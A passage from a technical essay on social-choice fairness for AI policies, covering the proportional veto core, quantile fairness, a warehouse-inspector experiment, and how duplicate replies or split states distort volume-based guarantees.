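Alamdari and colleagues use an algorithm from Chaudhury and colleagues to find a policy in the veto core. Each group's allowance is r = 1/n − ε/(n+1), slightly less than 1/n.

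1. Group 1 finds the threshold v₁ for which the policies with J₁(d) ≤ v₁ make up a fraction r of the polytope, and removes them.
2. Each later group does the same with the policies that are left. It removes the ones it likes least, again with a volume of r times that of the original polytope.
3. From what remains at the end, the algorithm picks the policy with the highest total return.

Each group finds its threshold by binary search. With returns rescaled from 0 to 1, it first tries 1/2, estimates the volume below that value, and moves up or down by half the remaining distance until the volume is close to its allowance. Returns are linear in occupancy, so each cut removes a half-space. The remaining set is always a polytope with one more linear condition, Jᵢ(d) ≥ vᵢ, for each group that has made its cut, and step 3 is an ordinary linear program.

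Something always remains. The n cuts remove a fraction n·r = 1 − nε/(n+1) of the volume, which leaves nε/(n+1). To show that any remaining policy d is in the ε-veto core, suppose a coalition S blocks it with a set O′. Each member removed only policies that it likes no better than d, but it prefers everything in O′ to d. So no member removed any part of O′. The members' cuts don't overlap, and together they have volume |S|·r, all of it outside O′. The fraction of policies in O′ is therefore at most

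1 − |S|·r = 1 − |S|/n + ε·|S|/(n+1),

which is less than 1 − |S|/n + ε because |S| is smaller than n+1. This is too little to block d.

The chosen policy is also Pareto optimal. If another policy were better for one group and no worse for the rest, it would also meet all the thresholds and have a higher total return, so the algorithm would not have chosen d in step 3.

Step 3 matters because membership in the ε-veto core is a weak test of efficiency. All groups together can block a policy only if the policies they all prefer to it make up at least a fraction ε of the total volume. Suppose there are ten possible replies, and all groups want the same one and value the others at zero. The policies that give this reply with probability above t make up a fraction (1−t)⁹ of the total volume. At t = 0.41 this fraction is about 0.009, so with ε = 0.01 the ε-veto core includes policies that give the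 reply everyone wants only 41% of the time.

The number of volume estimates the algorithm needs per group grows only with log(1/ε). Ten estimates locate a threshold to within a thousandth of the range of returns, so ten groups need about a hundred. Computing a volume exactly is hard in many dimensions, but a randomised method by Dyer, Frieze and Kannan approximates it in polynomial time. An error in an estimate can make a group cut too much and leave no policies, so Alamdari and colleagues advise checking that some remain after each cut. They also say that going beyond thousands of groups, states and actions will require better algorithms, so the method can't be applied directly to a language model's tokens.

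The algorithm finds one policy, not the whole veto core. Dong and colleagues describe computing the whole core, or even approximating it, as an open problem when there are infinitely many options. If groups differ in size, it is natural to let each cut a volume in proportion to its population. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) defines a veto core with such weights for finite lists of options.

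### Three groups with three favourite replies

In the earlier example, three equal groups have different favourite replies to a single request, and each group's return is the probability of its favourite. A policy gives the replies probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃ that add up to 1, so the policies form a triangle. The policies with x₁ ≥ v form a smaller triangle whose sides are 1−v times as long and whose area is (1−v)² of the whole. If ε is negligible, the algorithm runs as follows.

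- Group 1 leaves two thirds of the area, so (1−v₁)² = 2/3. The remaining triangle has sides of 0.816, and v₁ = 0.184.
- Group 2 leaves one third of the area, which is a triangle with sides of √(1/3) = 0.577. Its threshold is v₂ = 0.816 − 0.577 = 0.239.
- Group 3 removes everything except the corner it likes best, where x₃ = 0.577.

In the order they move, the groups get returns of about 0.18, 0.24 and 0.58. Each group's proportional share is 1/3, so the first two fall short, and group 1 gets only 55% of its share.

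Moving later is an advantage because earlier groups have already removed some of the policies that a later group dislikes. Group 1 must use part of its allowance to remove policies that give both itself and group 2 very little. Group 2 doesn't have to remove these again, so it can use its allowance to remove policies that it dislikes less.

The equal mixture, which gives everyone 1/3, is also in the veto core. Any one group prefers (2/3)² = 4/9 of all policies to it, but would need more than 2/3 to block it. Any two groups agree in preferring (1/3)² = 1/9 of all policies to it, but would need more than 1/3 to block it. No policy is better for all three. By the same tests, the veto core consists of all policies that give each reply a probability between 0.184 and 0.577. These policies form a hexagon covering about 19% of all policies, and the six possible orders of moving lead to its six corners.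 The ordinary core, by contrast, contains only the equal mixture, because no other policy meets everyone's proportional share.

The order matters even more with more groups. With ten groups and ten favourite replies, the first group leaves nine tenths of the volume, so (1−v₁)⁹ = 0.9 and v₁ is 0.012. The last group gets 0.1 to the power 1/9, or 0.77. Each group's proportional share is 0.1, and every group except the last gets less than two thirds of that.

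### Neither guarantee implies the other

A policy in the veto core can therefore give a group much less than its proportional share. The reverse also happens in the example of six requests, where the policies form a six-dimensional cube with one dimension for the probability of X on each request.

The policy that replies X to requests 5 and 6 only gives returns of 2, 2 and 15, which meet the proportional shares of 2, 2 and 6. But group 1 can block this policy without help from group 2. To do so, it must prefer a little over two thirds of the policies, by volume, to this one. Its return from a uniformly drawn policy is the sum of six independent random numbers between 0 and 1, which exceeds 2 about 92% of the time.

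Together, groups 1 and 2 can insist on a policy at least as good as two thirds of all policies, which means a return of at least 3.31 each. Group 3 can insist on a policy at least as good as one third of all policies, which means a return of at least 7.95. The veto core, again with negligible ε, consists of the Pareto optimal policies that meet both conditions.

| Policy | Returns | Proportional share | Core | Veto core |
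|---|---|---|---|---|
| X on requests 5 and 6 only | 2, 2, 15 | yes | no | no |
| Sequential algorithm, group 3 last | 3.31, 3.31, 11.75 | yes | no | yes |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 4.17, 4.17, 8.33 | yes | yes | yes |
| Sequential algorithm, group 3 first | 4.26, 4.26, 7.95 | yes | yes | yes |
| The end of the core that is worst for group 3 | 4.75, 4.75, 6 | yes | yes | no |

The proportional share is a fraction of the most a group could get, while the veto core compares what a policy gives the group with what other policies would give it. In the example of six requests, a random policy gives a group half its maximum on average, so doing at least as well as a third of all policies requires more than a third of the maximum. When ten replies compete for one request, a random policy gives a group's favourite reply a tenth of the probability on average and often much less, so the veto core guarantees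 the group almost nothing.

### Making the order matter less

In Moulin's procedure for finite lists, voters take turns using veto tokens against copies of the alternatives. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) cites proofs that an alternative is in the veto core exactly when this procedure can select it. So someone who sets the order of turns and knows all the voters' full rankings can make the procedure select any alternative in the veto core.

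Choosing the order at random treats the groups equally but can leave both worse off than they need to be. In the earlier example, two groups have opposite favourites and a third reply is worth 0.8 to both. Whichever group moves first gets 0.63 and the other gets 0.84. Tossing a coin for the order gives each an expected 0.74, less than the 0.8 each would get if the policy always gave the third reply. So the average of two policies in the veto core can lie outside it.

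Veto by consumption, Ianovski and Kondratev's rule in *Computing the proportional veto core*, does not put the voters in an order. Each alternative starts with a size of 1. All voters eat at the same speed, each starting with their worst alternative and moving on to the next worst when it is gone. The last alternative to disappear wins. In the example with 60 and 40 people, the 60 begin with c and the 40 with a. When c is gone, a third of a remains, and the 60 move on to b. Half of b is left when the 40 finish a, so b wins.

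The rule is anonymous and neutral, meaning that it does not depend on the names of voters or alternatives, and it always selects from the veto core. To prove the latter, suppose a coalition T could block the winner by proposing a set B. T's members would then eat only alternatives outside B as long as the winner remained. They eat a total of m·|T|/n over the whole process, which lasts m/n units of time. But the alternatives outside B have a total size of at most v(T), which is less than m·|T|/n, so T cannot block the winner.

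The same idea works approximately for a polytope if each group cuts thin slices in rotation instead of using its whole allowance at once. The existence proof still applies, because it depends only on how much each group cuts in total. For three groups with three favourites, the advantage of moving last shrinks as follows:

| Slices per group | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
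| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

In the limit, all three get their proportional share of 1/3. A hundred slices require a hundred times as many volume estimates. In the example with a third reply worth 0.8 to both groups, thin slices lead towards always giving that reply. But they don't guarantee the proportional share in general, because they still use only volumes.

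Sampling avoids volume estimates. Chooi and colleagues draw a random sample of alternatives, then repeatedly pick a random voter to eliminate the remaining alternative that voter likes least, until only one is left. With high probability, this winner is in the ε-veto core of the full set. The required sample size grows roughly as 1/ε², regardless of the number of voters, and Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives a sample size of about 10,800 alternatives.

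For an MDP, a developer could sample policies from the occupancy polytope and let randomly chosen groups veto them. The remaining policy would probably be inefficient, since it is only the best compromise in a random sample. But the developer can then use a linear program to look for a policy that is better for some groups and worse for none. Such a policy is still in the veto core, because no coalition prefers more policies to it than to the original.

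The order of vetoes also matters if a developer wants a ranked list of fallback options. In *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, Micha and Kizilkaya (2026) rank alternatives in reverse order of elimination and look for a veto guarantee that holds at every position but weakens further down the list. Simultaneous vetoes provide this guarantee, as do vetoes taken in a fixed rotation, but other schedules can fail.

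### Evidence from shared models and chatbot replies

Chaudhury and colleagues show that the veto core is non-empty for any measurable set of models and any measurable utilities. The result therefore covers neural networks, where averaging two good models may produce a bad one. In such settings, it can be impossible to guarantee every organisation even a small fraction of its proportional share. In their example, a model is a number between 0 and 1. One organisation's utility falls from 1 at the left end to zero a short distance away, and the other's does the same from the right end, so no model gives both positive utility.

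The veto core exists in this example because its guarantee is weaker. If each organisation benefits only from the 1% of models nearest its own end, the model in the middle is worthless to both. Yet each organisation ranks it at least as high as 99% of all models, and it is in the ε-veto core for ε = 0.05.

For real networks, Chaudhury and colleagues replace the space of all models with a finite pool. They train one model as usual, then let each organisation add variants that improve its own results. The organisations take turns striking out their least preferred models, and the remaining model with the highest total utility wins. One test used images of handwritten digits, with ten simulated organisations that saw the images at eight different angles. The least satisfied organisation ranked the winner at or above 89% of the pool, compared with 86% or 87% for three other training methods,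 which had similar total utility. On photographs of objects, with a hundred organisations and two angles, the new method reached 95% and the others 88% to 91%. These comparisons favour the new method because they measure rank within a pool the method itself generated.

Alamdari and colleagues do not include the veto core in their experiments on policies. The closest evidence for chatbots comes from Dong and colleagues, who ask which options a society should permit. In their version of the veto core, nobody can help block an option they find acceptable. They applied it to 319 prompts from the CoVal study, each with four replies. On 50 prompts, a coalition could veto at least one reply that a majority found acceptable. But on 52 prompts, their veto core permitted a reply that fewer than half of the people found acceptable.

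Majority approval and the veto core protect against different failures. Dong and colleagues combine the two by comparing a coalition's size with the number of people who accept the option, instead of with the whole population. At least half the people then approve of every option that isn't vetoed, and small coalitions have only slightly more than proportional power. For example, a coalition of 10% of the people can veto 11% of the options.

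## Quantile fairness and the warehouse experiment

The veto core guarantees less to each group as the number of groups grows. Quantile fairness instead sets one floor for every group. Write Fᵢ(v) for the fraction of the occupancy polytope, by volume, in which group i's return is at most v. A policy π is q-quantile fair if

Fᵢ(Jᵢ(π)) ≥ q for every group i.

Each group then likes π at least as much as it likes a fraction q of all policies. The policy's quantile for group i is Fᵢ(Jᵢ(π)). This quantile, like the veto core, doesn't depend on the unit or zero point of the group's rewards.

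### Why every group can have 37%

Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always has a quantile of at least 1/e, about 37%, for every group. This policy is the centroid of the occupancy polytope, the average of all the points in it.

To see why, cut the polytope into the policies that give group i at most as much as the centroid does and those that give it more. Returns are linear, so the cut is flat and passes through the centroid. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any such cut through a convex body with d dimensions leaves at least

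(d/(d+1))ᵈ

of the volume on each side. This is 1/2 for one dimension and 4/9 for two, and it falls towards 1/e as d grows. The centroid's quantile for group i is therefore above 1/e, and the same argument works for every other group.

According to *An improved stability result for Grünbaum's inequality* (2024), only cones reach the bound exactly. In a triangle, which is a two-dimensional cone, the centroid lies a third of the way from the base to the opposite corner. A cut through it parallel to the base therefore removes a smaller triangle whose sides are two thirds as long and whose area is 4/9 of the original. A group fares worst when the policy it likes least is at the tip of the cone.

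An example shows that the floor cannot be higher. Suppose three groups share a policy for one request with three possible replies, and each group objects to a different reply and is equally happy with the other two. Any policy they choose gives at least one of the replies at least a third of the time. For the group that objects to that reply, the policies no better than the chosen one make up at most (2/3)² = 4/9 of the triangle of possible policies. With k groups and k replies, the limit is ((k−1)/k)ᵏ⁻¹, which approaches 1/e as k grows.

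Alamdari and colleagues use a slightly different example, in which each group wants one reply and is indifferent among the rest. That version doesn't prove the point, because the smaller triangle then contains the policies the group prefers. The equal mixture has a quantile of 5/9 for every group when there are three replies, and about 63% when there are many. Their theorem is correct, but the example must use groups that each object to one reply.

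Economists had already found a similar threshold for elections. Suppose voters' ideal outcomes are spread evenly over a convex region, and each voter prefers whichever of two outcomes is closer to their ideal. If a rival outcome competes with the average of all the ideals, a flat cut separates the rival's supporters from the average, so they make up at most 1 − 1/e of the voters, or about 63%. Caplin and Nalebuff showed in *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988) that a 64% majority rule avoids electoral cycles when voters' attitudes are similar enough. Their *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991) gives conditions under which no rival can beat the mean voter's favourite under that rule.

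### Private goods are harder

Quantile fairness comes from work on private goods, where the known guarantees are much weaker. For n people, *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (2023) compares what a person receives with a random bundle that contains each good with probability 1/n. It shows that some division gives everyone a quantile of at least 1/(2e), about 18%, if a version of the Erdős Matching Conjecture in combinatorics holds. When the number of people is large and each person's values add up across goods, it proves a guarantee of about 5% without the conjecture.

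*Thinned Quantile Shares are Universally Feasible* (Jain, Mizgerd and Ravichandran, 2026) raises the conditional guarantee to 1/e, the highest possible. To see why it can't be higher, suppose n people share n−1 goods and each wants only to get at least one. Somebody gets nothing, and a random bundle is empty with probability (1−1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which approaches 1/e as n grows. The limit is the same for n groups that object to n different replies.

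Without the conjecture, Jain and colleagues have to make the random bundle smaller. It contains each good with probability c/n, and each person's bundle is at least as good as a fraction e⁻ᶜ of such random bundles. When there are many people, they can use c = 1/10, so everyone does at least as well as 90% of random bundles that hold, on average, a tenth of an equal share. When there are fewer people, they use c = 1/250.

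Quantile guarantees are easier to achieve for policies because groups can mix them. The same guarantee also holds for policies that impose burdens, since Grünbaum's bound applies to both sides of the cut. *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* shows, however, that no such constant guarantee exists for private chores.

### The same floor for large and small groups

The centroid doesn't depend on anybody's preferences, so its guarantee also covers groups that the developer didn't list. For the same reason, it can be very wasteful. If every group wants the same one of ten replies, the centroid gives that reply only 10% of the time. Alamdari and colleagues therefore look for the max-quantile policy, which guarantees every group the highest quantile that all of them can have at once.

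In the example of six requests, the centroid is a fair coin toss on every request. The last two columns show the quantile of each policy:

| Policy | Returns | Groups 1 and 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 6, 6, 0 | 100% | 0% |
| X on requests 5 and 6 only | 2, 2, 15 | 8% | 99.7% |
| Fair coin on every request | 3, 3, 9 | 50% | 50% |
| Max-quantile | 3.54, 3.54, 10.83 | 77% | 77% |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 4.17, 4.17, 8.33 | 95% | 39% |

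The 37% floor excludes the policy with returns of 2, 2 and 15, which the proportional share allows. But the max-quantile policy is outside the ordinary core, because groups 1 and 2 can together claim 4 each. If group 2 left, the max-quantile policy would stay the same.

This disregard for numbers is clearest with a single request. If a policy replies X with probability p, its quantile is p for the groups that want X and 1−p for those that want Y. If one group wants Y, max-quantile therefore sets p to one half whether two groups want X or ninety-nine do. The veto core would set p close to two thirds in the first case and close to 99% in the second. Under max-quantile, a faction can't gain influence by registering twice, but a tiny faction with unusual preferences can move the policy as much as a large one.

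With two groups, the veto core guarantees each a quantile of about one half, which is higher than the general floor of 37%. With three or more groups, the 37% floor is the better guarantee for a group on its own. But a group at the 37% quantile can still get a low return. For example, if ten groups each have a different favourite reply, a group at that quantile gets its favourite about 5% of the time, half its proportional share.

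### Searching for the highest quantile

The max-quantile algorithm is a binary search over q:

1. Pick a value of q, starting with one half.
2. For each group, find the return vᵢ that exceeds or equals its return from exactly a fraction q of all policies.
3. Use a linear program to check whether any point of the occupancy polytope gives every group at least vᵢ.
4. If such a point exists, try a higher q, and otherwise a lower one.
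5. At the highest feasible q, choose the policy with the largest total return that still meets every threshold.

Ten rounds of binary search determine q to within a thousandth. Finding each vᵢ takes a second binary search, as in the veto core algorithm. Unlike that algorithm, this one does not order the groups, because each group's threshold depends only on its own rewards and the full polytope.

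Step 5 makes the result Pareto optimal, but it also reintroduces a sum of returns, which depends on the units unless the developer has rescaled everyone's returns. If one group can't do any better, several policies may have the same lowest quantile but differ in what they give the other groups, and the algorithm then picks the one with the highest total return. Choosing instead by the second-lowest quantile, then the third, would avoid the sum.

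Alamdari and colleagues also adapt two voting rules. Under α-approval, each group approves the policies whose quantile for that group is at least α, and the rule picks the policy with the most approvals. There is always a policy that every group approves when α is at most 1/e. Finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard when α is above 7/8, but in practice a mixed-integer program with one yes-or-no variable per group finds it. The Borda rule picks the policy with the highest sum of quantiles across groups. A q-quantile fair policy always achieves at least a fraction q of the highest possible sum, because it gives every group a quantile of at least q and no quantile can exceed 1. However, a policy with the highest sum may not be quantile fair. For example, if two groups want the reply X and one wants Y, the Borda rule picks a policy that always replies X.

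### Five warehouses

Alamdari and colleagues test these rules on a simulated inspector who looks after five warehouses. Each warehouse is in a normal, risky or incident stage, which makes 3⁵ = 243 states. At every step, the inspector either monitors one warehouse or does nothing, so there are six actions. Monitoring returns a warehouse to normal. An unmonitored warehouse moves from normal to risky, or from risky to incident, with probabilities drawn at random between 0.5 and 0.8.

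Each agent cares about certain warehouses. An incident at one of them gives the agent a penalty of 100 to 250, depending on the warehouse, at every step until the inspector monitors it. The experiment multiplies these penalties by a random scale for each agent, ranging from 0.25 to the number of agents. Monitoring gives every agent a penalty of 1. So the agents differ in which warehouses matter to them, and their reward scales can differ by a factor of up to 20 with five agents and 40 with ten.

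In the symmetric scenario, five agents each care about a different warehouse. In the other, ten agents each care about a random subset of warehouses. The researchers estimated each agent's Fᵢ by sampling 500,000 random policies per instance and fitting a smooth curve to the agent's returns, instead of computing volumes. They averaged the results over ten instances.

The warehouse experiment compared max-quantile, Borda and approval at 80% and 90% with the utilitarian rule, which maximises the total return, and the egalitarian rule, which puts the worst-off agent first. Each agent's return was rescaled so that its worst policy counts as 0 and its best as 1. The Gini index is zero when all these rescaled returns are equal, and Nash welfare is their geometric mean. The table gives averages with standard errors.

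| Rule | Gini, 5 agents | Nash welfare, 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Nash welfare, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-quantile | 0.019 ± 0.002 | 0.536 ± 0.006 | 0.063 ± 0.007 | 0.647 ± 0.023 |
| Borda | 0.023 ± 0.002 | 0.536 ± 0.006 | 0.103 ± 0.008 | 0.680 ± 0.026 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 ± 0.006 | 0.529 ± 0.005 | 0.126 ± 0.003 | 0.675 ± 0.021 |
| 80% approval | 0.123 ± 0.005 | 0.519 ± 0.005 | 0.135 ± 0.004 | 0.674 ± 0.020 |
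| Egalitarian | 0.286 ± 0.030 | 0.221 ± 0.072 | 0.213 ± 0.021 | 0.466 ± 0.058 |
| Utilitarian | 0.439 ± 0.009 | 0.050 ± 0.017 | 0.202 ± 0.018 | 0.574 ± 0.047 |

In the symmetric scenario, max-quantile gives all five agents nearly the same return, and Borda's returns are almost as equal. The utilitarian rule's returns are extremely unequal. Their Gini index is above 0.4, the value it would have if two of the five agents got nothing and the other three got equal amounts.

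With ten agents, max-quantile clearly gives the most equal returns, but Borda and both approval rules have slightly higher Nash welfare. Nash welfare is a geometric mean, which is never higher than the ordinary average, so agents under Borda get at least 68% of their range on average. Under max-quantile, where returns are nearly equal, the average is probably around 65%, so the extra equality seems to come with an average return a few percentage points lower.

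Every rule took less than ten minutes to run on a 32-core machine. Sampling the policies and computing their returns took much longer, up to two hours per instance with 20 parallel processes.

### Rules that were missing from the comparison

The researchers applied the utilitarian and egalitarian rules to returns in the agents' original units but judged every rule on rescaled returns. An agent whose returns are on a large scale dominates the total, and it also looks worst off because its losses are the largest numbers. The experiment therefore confirms that rules based on raw returns are sensitive to units, but it doesn't show that rules based on volume are better than rescaling the returns and then applying an ordinary welfare function.

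A rescaled egalitarian rule would, by definition, give the worst-off agent at least as high a rescaled return as max-quantile. Similarly, a policy that maximises the product of rescaled returns would have at least as much Nash welfare as any rule in the table, and it would be in the core if each agent's worst policy counts as zero. Finding it requires a convex program with only 243 × 6 = 1,458 variables. Rescaling by the worst policy seems fairly harmless for warehouses, though it is risky for a chatbot that could insult people.

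The comparison also omits the proportional veto core, which would have been particularly informative because the ten agents' interests overlap. A warehouse that seven agents care about arguably deserves more attention than one that matters to a single agent, and the Gini index doesn't measure whether it gets more. Finally, Alamdari and colleagues don't specify how they drew the random policies, and picking action probabilities at random in each state generally doesn't sample the occupancy polytope evenly.

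### Larger problems since 2024

The largest published test of max-quantile still seems to be the one with 243 states, six actions and ten agents. Research on fair policies for larger systems still mostly uses the size of rewards, as in FairDICE by Kim and colleagues and the work of Siddique and colleagues. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) considers a family of welfare functions that runs from the minimum return through the geometric mean to the ordinary average, and builds a portfolio of policies to cover it. These functions require strictly positive returns, so the developer again has to choose a zero point.

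In the closest follow-up on rankings, Chooi and colleagues study the veto core and consider single statements instead of policies. They used ChatGPT to write statements on various topics and to simulate how people with different personas would rank them. Their sampling method reliably chose statements in or near the veto core, while two common voting rules, plurality and Schulze, sometimes chose statements far outside it. Statements written by a language model to find common ground also did well, unless the model was poorly matched to the population.

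A developer could estimate quantiles for statements in the same way, by sampling statements from a model and checking what fraction each group likes no better than the chosen one. About 10,000 samples would give each quantile to within a percentage point. But the 37% guarantee would no longer apply, because a single statement can't be a mixture of others. If three groups each rank a different one of three equally likely statements last, any chosen statement has a quantile of one third for the group that ranks it last. With n groups and n statements, that quantile is 1/n, so the guaranteed quantile again falls as the number of groups grows.

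## What the volume of policies measures

The veto core and quantile fairness measure sets of policies by their volume in the occupancy polytope. They therefore don't depend on the unit or zero point of anyone's rewards, but they do assume that equal volumes of policies deserve equal weight. It isn't obvious why a uniform draw over policies should determine how much influence a group has. Two calculations that go beyond the work of Alamdari and colleagues show the consequences of letting it do so.

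### A second copy of one reply

In the example with a single request, groups 1 and 2 want reply X and group 3 wants Y. The veto core gives X a probability p of 2/3. If the model can also give Y′, a rewording that every group values exactly as much as Y, then a policy divides its probability among three replies, and the policies form a triangle instead of a line. The policies that give X a probability above p form a smaller triangle with sides 1−p times as long, which covers (1−p)² of the area.

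Groups 1 and 2 prefer these policies, and they can block p if (1−p)² is more than 1/3. Group 3 prefers all the policies that give X less than p, and it can block p if 1 − (1−p)² is more than 2/3, which means that (1−p)² is less than 1/3. Only one value survives:

(1−p)² = 1/3, so p = 1 − 1/√3 ≈ 0.423.

Two thirds of the population now get their reply less than half the time, because of a rewording that makes no difference to anyone. The core stays at 2/3 because it depends only on the groups' returns, which are still p, p and 1−p.

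| Available replies | X under the veto core | X under max-quantile | X under the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| X and two copies of Y | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| X and ten copies of Y | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Two copies of X, and Y | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Ten copies of each | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Adding copies evenly doesn't help, as the last row shows. This is a practical problem because almost any reply from a language model can be reworded in countless ways.

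Replies that nobody wants also take up volume. As a result, the insult Z takes away group 3's say under the veto core, as it did under Nash welfare, even though changing the zero point of group 3's rewards doesn't affect the core. Suppose the replies are X, Y and Z, with Z worth 0 to groups 1 and 2 and −1 to group 3. For groups 1 and 2, Z is another reply that isn't X, so they can block only values of p below 0.423. Group 3 gets 1−p from a policy that never uses Z. It prefers policies in which the probability of Y minus that of Z exceeds 1−p, and these cover p²/2 of the triangle. That is at most half, and group 3 needs two thirds to block a policy, so it can't block anything. The veto core now includes every p from 0.423 to 1.

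### More decisions, more equality

The second calculation changes the number of states. Two camps, with 90% and 10% of the population, want opposite replies to each of m types of request. All types are equally frequent, and replies don't affect which requests come next. A policy sets the probability of giving the majority's preferred reply to each type. The majority's return u is the average of these m probabilities, and the minority's return is 1−u.

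In a uniformly drawn policy, the m probabilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. F(u) is the fraction of policies that give the majority a return of at most u. The majority blocks u if it prefers more than 10% of all policies to one that gives it u, which happens when F(u) is below 0.9. The minority blocks u if it prefers more than 90% of all policies to that one, which happens when F(u) is above 0.9. The veto core therefore gives the majority the return u at which F(u) = 0.9.

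For m = 1, F(u) = u and the majority gets 0.9. For m = 2, Alamdari and colleagues work out the distribution as part of a proof about approval voting. The fraction of policies whose two probabilities add up to at most v is 1 − (2−v)²/2 when v is between 1 and 2. Setting this to 0.9 gives v = 1.55, an average of 0.78. For larger m, the average is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(12m), so

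u ≈ 1/2 + 1.28/√(12m),

where 1.28 is the 90% point of the standard normal distribution. Other majorities follow in the same way:

| Size of the majority | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 6 | m = 100 | m = 10,000 | Core, any m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

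This is because volume concentrates around policies that give the majority about half of what it wants. With 100 types of request, 92% of all policies give it between 45% and 55%, and only about one in 10⁵⁸ gives it 90% or more. The minority therefore prefers practically every other policy to the one in the core, and blocks it easily.

The number m counts the distinctions a developer draws, which may be unrelated to what people disagree about. If a developer splits one type of request into 100 equally frequent subtypes, say by the time of day, the 90% camp drops from 0.90 to 0.54. When frequencies are unequal, m is effectively 1 divided by the sum of the squared frequencies. If one type makes up half of all traffic and 99 others share the rest equally, the spread of returns is the same as with about four equally frequent types.

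In the example of six requests, the Nash policy has returns of 4.17, 4.17 and 8.33 and is in both the core and the veto core. Splitting each type of request into 100 identical subtypes raises the return group 3 can insist on from 7.95 to 8.90, so the Nash policy is no longer in the veto core. The core gives groups 1 and 2 between 4 and 4.75 each, and the veto core now gives them between 3.03 and 4.03, so the two barely overlap. The max-quantile policy hardly changes, but its quantile rises from 77% to almost 100%.

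### Who might want this

With 100 types of request, the veto core gives the 10% camp its preferred reply 46% of the time. Someone who sees the camps as parties to a treaty may welcome the drift towards equality. *k-ApprovalVeto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) contrasts the majority principle, which aims at a good outcome for as many people as possible, with the minority principle, which protects smaller groups from very bad outcomes.

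Under this protection, the average person gets their preferred reply 53% of the time, compared with 82% in the core. The protection also has little to do with the minority's needs. A camp of 1% would get its preferred reply 43% of the time, however much it cared about the replies. Nor does the drift reliably lead to equality, because returns concentrate around what a random policy gives. If each of the 100 requests has two wordings of the minority's reply and one of the majority's, the 90% camp gets its reply only 36% of the time.

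Proportional influence would give a tenth of the population about a tenth of the say, however many decisions there are. But under the veto core, the size of a camp has almost no effect on the result when m is large. A developer who wants the two camps to count equally can do this more directly by giving them equal weight in Nash welfare, which sets u to one half for every m.

The guarantees differ in what can change them when people's preferences stay the same:

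| Guarantee | Unit of rewards | Zero point | Duplicate actions | Number of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional share | ignores | depends | ignores | ignores |
| Round-robin share | ignores | depends | ignores | depends |
| Core | ignores | depends | ignores | ignores |
| Veto core, by volume | ignores | ignores | depends | depends |
| Quantile fairness, by volume | ignores | ignores | depends | depends |

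The last column refers to splitting a state into identical parts. The last two guarantees compare numbers of policies instead of returns, so they require a way to count policies.

### A chosen yardstick

Chooi and colleagues make that choice explicit. They replace volume with a reference distribution D over the alternatives, and a coalition blocks an alternative if all its members prefer a set that is large enough under D. Volume is the special case in which D is uniform. They argue that any rule that treats all alternatives alike implicitly uses uniform weights, and that these can be a poor choice. Suppose the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1, and 99 people like only 0 while one person likes only 1. Both numbers have zero volume, so a rule based on volume can discard the only two options anyone likes.

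The effect of D is easiest to see when people have to choose between two kinds of statement, A and B. Let a fraction w of people prefer A, and let D give A a probability of q. Those who prefer A can block B if q is more than 1−w. Those who prefer B can block A if 1−q is more than w. So, ignoring ties and the tolerance ε, A wins exactly when

w + q > 1.

The reference distribution therefore has as much influence on the outcome as the whole population. In an example from Chooi and colleagues, a language model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. The formula protects the minority, because the insult could win only if more than 99% of people preferred it. But if a model writes secular replies 95% of the time, a secular reply wins as soon as more than 5% of people prefer it, even if everyone else prefers a different reply.

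Kizilkaya and Kempe show that such weights can adjust the balance between majority rule and minority protection. In their family of voting rules, a candidate's weight is proportional to the number of voters who rank it among their top k. Suppose seven voters rank three candidates a, b, c and five rank them b, a, c. With k = 3, all candidates have equal weight, and the veto core contains both a and b. With k = 2, c has no weight, and the core contains only a. So under equal weights, b is in the core only because c, which everyone ranks last, is also a candidate.

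One way to measure the majority's loss is to treat voters and candidates as points in space, with voters preferring closer candidates. With k = 1, the total distance from voters to the winner is at most three times the lowest possible total. With equal weights and m candidates, it can be up to 2m−1 times the lowest total. Raising k gives minorities more protection from the candidates they like least, so choosing the weights is partly a political decision.

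### Finding common ground by sampling

A developer can use a reference distribution they can't write down, as long as they can draw samples from it. Chooi and colleagues prove that the ε-veto core always has a probability of at least ε under D, so for ε = 0.1, 30 statements drawn from D are enough to include a member of the core with 95% probability. Identifying which statement is the member takes a larger sample, of order 1/ε², which is what their veto method uses. To see why, suppose half the population prefers A and half prefers B. By the formula above, A wins if q is slightly above one half and B wins if q is slightly below, and telling these cases apart takes a large sample.

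Experiments with simulated voters measured each statement's critical ε, the smallest tolerance at which no coalition can block it. Each topic had 100 people and 100 statements, but the voting rules used only 20 of each. On abortion, the average critical ε was 0.001 for veto by consumption, 0.008 for Borda, 0.011 for Schulze and 0.087 for plurality, compared with 0.061 for a statement picked at random. The rules came in the same order on real election data.

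Small samples therefore seem to work well in practice. But the experiments score every statement with the same D that defines the veto core, so they can't show whether D is a fair measure. Models poorly matched to the population did badly, which suggests caution about using a language model for this purpose. When all the simulated voters were conservative, a model given only the topic wrote statements on abortion with an average critical ε of 0.28, worse than the 0.18 of a random statement. Giving it descriptions of 20 of the voters reduced the average to 0.11, still far above the 0.001 of veto by consumption.

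### Should copies count?

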